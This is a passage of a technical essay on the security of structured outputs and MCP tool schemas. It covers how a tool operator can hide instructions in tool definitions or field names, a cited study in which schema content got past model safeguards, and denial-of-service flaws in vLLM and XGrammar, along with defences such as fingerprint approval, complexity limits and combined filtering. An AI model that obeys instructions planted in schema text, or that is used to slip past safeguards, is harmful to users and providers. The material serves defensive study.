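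MCP leaves it to the application whether to enforce the schema with constrained decoding. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a page of the company's documentation, a developer can mark a tool as strict, and the service then compiles its input schema into a grammar. Without that mark, the model reads the schema but may write a call that breaks it. (An MCP definition can also contain an output schema. This describes the results that the tool sends back and doesn't constrain the model.)

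### Working against the provider or the user

A customer who writes a schema usually writes the prompt as well. If the customer wants something the provider forbids, the attacker is the model's own user, so this isn't prompt injection. The provider has to protect the public from forbidden outputs and also protect the other customers who share its computers. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025), a paper by Zhang and others for the CCS 2026 security conference, reports that content in a schema got past safeguards in tests on 13 models.

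A tool's operator can instead work against the user. When the user asks for a route, for example, the operator's definition can lead the model to do something else. This is prompt injection, and the user may never see the text responsible. Users often combine tools from several servers in one session. The definitions then share a prompt, so one server's definition can affect how the model uses another server's tools. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore describe risk as a property of the session. A tool for searching emails, for instance, is more dangerous when the session also includes a tool that can send data elsewhere.

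A provider can't treat every customer as an attacker, because nearly all of them have ordinary reasons for sending a schema.

### Answers the schema leaves out

Suppose a taxi firm runs the route planner, and its schema allows only "taxi" and "shared taxi" as the mode of travel. The user has asked to go by train. As with the mixed hotel review, the mask removes the model's most probable answer. Even if the model gives "train" a probability of 0.95, the firm receives a valid request for a ride the user didn't ask for.

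A validator would find nothing wrong with this call. With a trusted schema, the guarantee was that output(T, d) ∈ L(G) for any instructions T and data d. If an outsider contributes a to the grammar, it becomes

output(T, d) ∈ L(G(a)).

This is true for every a, but it is as empty as the guarantee for a prepared statement whose template an attacker wrote.

A schema can also prevent the model from leaving a field blank. The taxi firm might add a compulsory field for the user's phone number. If the number is somewhere in the prompt, the model will probably supply it, and otherwise it may make one up. OpenAI tells developers to make every field compulsory when they use constrained decoding. A field can still accept null, but only if the schema's author allows it. OpenAI also warns that its models always try to follow the schema, so an unrelated input can lead to invented values.

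In many applications the model can avoid the problem by not calling the tool. It might instead tell the user that this planner has no trains. The model can't do this when a schema covers its whole answer.

### Words the model reads and repeats

Besides its rules, a schema contains field names, descriptions and permitted values in the author's own words. The grammar doesn't depend on the descriptions, and Anthropic reuses a compiled grammar when a developer changes only a description. But descriptions still affect the model. OpenAI recommends clear names and descriptions, and Google's *Structured outputs* advises developers to use descriptions to guide the model.

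When a customer sets a schema for the answer, Anthropic's service also adds a system message that explains the expected format. That message probably repeats at least the field names. If an untrusted person chose those names, that person's words may end up in the system message, which models are trained to give the highest priority.

Anthropic's engine can't enforce some schema rules, such as a minimum value of 100 for a number. Most of Anthropic's software libraries remove such a rule from the schema and add it to the field's description as text. Some then check the finished answer against the original schema. This check makes the rule reliable, because the model may ignore a minimum that appears only in the description. A developer who limits numbers to stop them from carrying long messages also needs this check.

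*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) studies how field names, which JSON calls keys, affect models' output. One experiment compares models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when an instruction appears in a field name, elsewhere, or not at all. The setting is harmless, but an attacker who writes the schema can put instructions in field names just as a developer can.

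Field names can influence the model twice, because they also become part of the output it continues. Developers rely on this when they put a "reasoning" field before the answer.

Tool definitions create a difficulty for systems that separate a privileged model from a quarantined one. The privileged model never reads emails, so its next-token probabilities were P(w | T). To plan anything, though, it has to know which tools exist. If s is the text of the tool definitions, the probabilities are really

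P(w | T, s).

This is harmless if the developer wrote s, but if an untrusted operator wrote it, s reaches the privileged model directly, just as an email does in an ordinary single-model assistant. The developer has to vet the definitions before the privileged model reads them.

An untrusted author also undermines counting bits, because an attacker who writes the options can make each one a paragraph long. A list with one option gives the model log₂ 1 = 0 bits of choice, but the answer can still carry that paragraph to the next program or model that reads it.

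### Flaws in vLLM and XGrammar

The engine compiles a schema before the model produces its first token, so checking the output can't prevent a schema from using too much time or memory. Even a short schema can take a lot of work to compile. An object with n optional fields has 2ⁿ combinations of fields, and Anthropic warns that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space.

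The developers of vLLM and XGrammar, one of the engines vLLM uses, have disclosed several flaws of this kind. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32381* (2025) describes one in XGrammar's cache, which stores compiled grammars for later requests. The cache had no maximum size, so many small requests with different schemas could eventually fill the server's memory. OSV's *GHSA-389x-67px-mjg3*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the fix as a limit on the cache's size, which vLLM then used.

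vLLM had a similar problem with Outlines, another engine, whose cache was on disk. Corgea's *vLLM denial of service via outlines unbounded cache on disk* notes that vLLM switched this cache on by default, and recommends leaving it off unless an administrator chooses to use it.

vLLM accepts regular expressions as well as JSON schemas as constraints, and in May 2025 its developers disclosed that a malformed regular expression could crash the server. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48943* (2025) mentions a similar flaw in vLLM's handling of schemas. XGrammar had two more flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) reports that a new grammar optimiser was extremely slow with grammars longer than 100,000 characters, which version 0.1.24 fixed. In March 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) reported that deeply nested grammars could crash the program, which version 0.1.32 fixed.

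The most severe of these flaws became public in July 2026. vLLM passed a user's regular expression to XGrammar or Outlines without a time limit on compiling it. According to Rapid7, a single request could hang one of the server's worker processes indefinitely. With Outlines, vLLM checked the expression for unsupported features but didn't estimate how much work the expression would need. OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.7 out of 10. vLLM fixed it in version 0.24.0.

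About five weeks later, vLLM's developers announced the same flaw in the code for a different engine, lm-format-enforcer. The title of OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) describes it as a "missed sibling" of the July flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) states that a request from someone without an account could occupy a processor core and stall the engine. Version 0.26.0 fixed it. Drupal had likewise fixed its handling of array keys in one place and later found the same mistake in another. A server with several engines would be safer if it applied one time limit before passing a pattern to any of them.

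These flaws let an attacker slow or stop a service. They are rated as causing no loss of confidentiality and no change to data, so they are less serious than a SQL injection that exposes every customer's card number. But a provider's customers often share servers, so one customer's schema could interrupt service for many others.

### Refusing schemas and approving them in advance

Systems that received SQL, XML and other languages could refuse a grammar from outside, offer a fixed list of grammars, restrict the language, or check the grammar and cap the resources used to process it. All four options are possible for schemas, but they have different drawbacks.

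Providers can hardly refuse all customers' schemas, because customers pay for this feature. They can instead offer everyone the same grammar, as OpenAI's JSON mode roughly does. JSON mode ensures that the output is valid JSON, but not that it has any particular fields, so the developer has to validate the answer and may have to ask again. JSON also permits blank space between its parts, so if the developer forgets to ask for JSON in the prompt, the model may produce blank space until it reaches its length limit. OpenAI's service returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the prompt.

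An application that connects to outside tools can refuse only the schemas that come from untrusted parties. With Anthropic's models, the developer can mark the application's own tools as strict and leave tools run by untrusted parties unmarked. The engine then never compiles an untrusted schema, so no mask limits the model to the options in one. The model will produce some malformed calls to the unmarked tools, and the application has to detect them. The model also still reads those tools' definitions, so leaving them unmarked doesn't protect against instructions in the definitions.

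The application can keep those instructions out only by not loading the tool. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most applications treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it and make no further distinctions. This is a weak sign, because a user who installs a route planner has probably not read its tool definitions.

A fixed list of approved definitions is stricter. A company can review each tool and allow its staff to use only those on the list. Each review takes time, and users can no longer freely add tools nobody planned for, which is part of MCP's appeal. The reviewer can also miss something.

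### Approval of changed tool definitions

A server can change a tool's definition after someone has approved it. The Model Context Protocol page on tools allows a server's set of tools to change over time. The protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that a server supporting change notices send one to every client that has subscribed to them. The page's security advice doesn't include a step for approving a changed definition.

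An application can add this step itself. When a user or administrator approves a tool, the application stores a fingerprint of the tool's definition, a short code that depends on every character. It recomputes the fingerprint each time it fetches the definition again. If the new fingerprint differs from the stored one, the application withholds the tool from the model until someone approves the new version. It should make this check even if the server sent no notice of a change, since a dishonest operator would not send one.

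The July 2026 version of MCP lets a server state how long an application may reuse a list of tools. This saves requests but doesn't replace approval. When the time runs out, an application that simply fetches a new list accepts whatever the server now sends.

Users are asked to approve harmless changes too. An operator who corrects a spelling mistake triggers the same question as one who adds a field for phone numbers, so users may tire of the questions, as they can with CaMeL's. Showing only the changed words would help.

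The fingerprint also covers only the definition, so the operator can change what the tool does with the values it receives without changing the definition. MCP definitions can include hints, such as one marking a tool as read-only, but the maintainers point out that a server can give this hint and still delete the user's files. Where a user needs a guarantee, they recommend network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited part of the computer.

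### Smaller schema languages

The three providers support different parts of JSON Schema:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supported | Not supported by the engine | Supported |
| Published limits | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | 20 strict tools, 24 optional fields, 16 fields with alternative types | No figures |

Anthropic also rejects recursive schemas, in which a definition refers to itself, such as a comment whose replies are also comments. OpenAI accepts them, and its documentation uses one to describe a web page whose parts can contain further parts. Without recursion, a developer has to choose a maximum depth and write out each level of nesting separately.

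According to Google's page, the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, but the page doesn't give a threshold. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a developer on Google's forum complained that this leads to a lot of trial and error, and said that OpenAI's and Grok's models had accepted the same schema. Vague limits mostly inconvenience honest customers, because an attacker can also find the limits by trial and error.

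MCP has moved in the opposite direction. Its input schemas used to allow little more than a list of fields, with the compulsory ones marked. Since July 2026 they can use the full schema language, including alternatives, conditions and references to other definitions, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced with the release candidate. The proposal behind the change gives the example of a tool that finds a record by either its number or its name, which the old rules couldn't express.

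An application may now receive a valid tool definition that its model provider won't compile. For example, MCP allows the keyword `oneOf`, which requires exactly one of several alternatives to apply, but Anthropic's engine doesn't support it. The developer can rewrite the schema or leave the tool unmarked as strict. Anthropic suggests replacing `oneOf` with `anyOf`, but this loosens the rule, because `anyOf` also accepts a value that fits two alternatives at once. If the difference matters, the application has to check the call for such values afterwards.

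A JSON schema can refer to a definition at a web address, which creates the same danger as XML's external entities. The proposal cites malicious tool definitions as a concern. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids fetching these definitions automatically, and recommends rejecting a schema with an unresolved reference instead of treating the missing part as allowing any value. Anthropic doesn't accept external references.

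A smaller schema language restricts a schema's structure but hardly restricts the words it can contain. OpenAI limits the names and listed values in a schema to 120,000 characters in total, enough for about 20,000 words of English. This limit keeps the engine's work manageable, but it doesn't reliably keep out instructions.

### Limits on the cost of a schema

Anthropic refuses some schemas before compiling them and stops compiling others partway through. Its limits on optional fields and alternative types apply to the combined total across all strict schemas in a request. A limit of 24 optional fields still allows about 16.8 million (2²⁴) combinations, and several features can interact in ways that can't be predicted from any single count. Anthropic therefore also limits the size of the compiled grammar and, as a last resort, stops compiling after 180 seconds.

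Some honest customers write schemas that exceed these limits. Anthropic advises customers to make fields required, flatten nested structures or split the work between several requests. Making fields required can work against good schema design, because the model may invent a value for a required field that doesn't accept null, while one that does accept null counts towards the limit on alternative types.

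Capping the complexity of each schema doesn't limit the total resources that many schemas can use. The requests that could fill XGrammar's cache were each small and would have passed almost any complexity test. A provider also needs to limit how many new schemas one customer can submit and how much memory the compiled grammars can occupy. Caching helps ordinary customers, who tend to send the same schema repeatedly. Anthropic keeps compiled grammars for 24 hours after their last use.

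MCP applications need limits as well, because they check a tool's inputs and results on the user's side against the operator's schemas. The specification again only recommends maximums for a schema's depth, its number of parts, or the time spent on each check, so software can comply with MCP without having any such limits. ExMCP, a library for the Elixir programming language, limits a schema's size, depth and number of parts, as well as the time for each check, and rejects any schema that exceeds a limit.

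### Refusals outside the schema

If every valid answer has to contain a route, a model that considers the request unsafe has no valid way to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic solve this by letting refusals override the schema. OpenAI's service returns a refusal in a separate field. Anthropic's reports it as the reason the model stopped, and notes that the refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the output might not match. The guarantee is then

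output(T, d) ∈ L(G) ∪ R,

where R contains refusals, along with outputs that reached the length limit or that the provider's content filter interrupted. The author of the schema controls L(G) but can't remove anything from R.

The developer has to write code for these cases. Anthropic's service charges for the tokens in a refusal and sends it with the same status code as an ordinary answer, so a program that checks only the status code may try to parse the refusal as JSON. The program should check the reason for stopping before it parses the response.

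A separate channel lets the model return a refusal, but the model must still recognise that it should refuse, and the schema's text is part of the input to that decision. The channel also doesn't help when a request is safe but no option fits. The user who wanted a train needs an option such as "none of these", which the taxi firm has no reason to add.

### Reviewing the schema and prompt together

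Many providers and applications filter incoming requests. A filter that examines only the messages misses text in the schema, which the model also reads. The filter should examine the prompt together with the schema's field names, descriptions and permitted values. Reviewing them separately isn't enough, because the meaning of a field may depend on the message, and vice versa.

A schema field can count as a request. According to Anthropic's documentation, a field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, and Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead. The service also compiles schemas and caches them separately from messages. Cached schemas don't have the same protections for medical information, so Anthropic tells customers not to put such information in field names or permitted values. This difference concerns privacy and isn't evidence that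 Anthropic's safety checks overlook schemas, but a developer building a filter could easily overlook them.

A combined review takes more computation, since a schema can be longer than the message, and raises the risk of false alarms. One of Google's example schemas is for a spam detection tool, and its permitted values include "phishing" and "scam". A filter that searched for suspicious words would block this harmless schema. A language model can judge the context better, but it sometimes makes mistakes, and an attacker may have written the text it reviews.

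### Checks on the finished output

An application can also check the model's output. If an untrusted person wrote the schema, validating the output against it would be pointless, so the application needs its own rules. The shop that received orders in a supplier's grammar had such rules in its own grammar H. A route planner might accept only journeys that start and end where the user asked.

Providers recommend checking values even when the developer wrote the schema. Google's page says applications should be prepared to handle answers that fit the schema but have the wrong meaning. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores schema fit and meaning separately for five small models on 14 tasks under three decoding conditions, and its full title refers to a "semantic gap" that depends on model size.

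Even comparing the answer with a list can fail. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of listed values, so its service may return "Conversation Topic 3" without an error when the schema contains "Conversation topic 3". A program that looks for an exact match will reject the answer and may then take the wrong default action. Anthropic recommends ignoring case in the comparison and avoiding values that differ only in their capitals.

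Checking also takes time. OpenAI lets applications use fields as the model generates them, so a user can start reading an answer before it is complete. An application that has to inspect the whole answer first loses this advantage. The delay matters less for a tool call, which usually has no effect until the application sends it.

Before that happens, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends showing the user the values, partly to prevent private data from leaking. The taxi firm's customer would then see "shared taxi" and a phone number, and could cancel. The specification also requires applications to get the user's consent before they use any tool, but according to the specification, the protocol can't enforce this. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard requests for consent as friction and rely on sandboxing.

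Ordinary software can take over some of these decisions. A policy like those in CaMeL could forbid the application from sending phone numbers to the taxi firm, whatever the tool's definition specifies. The choice between a train and a taxi is harder to put into a rule, because the rule would depend on which one the user wanted.
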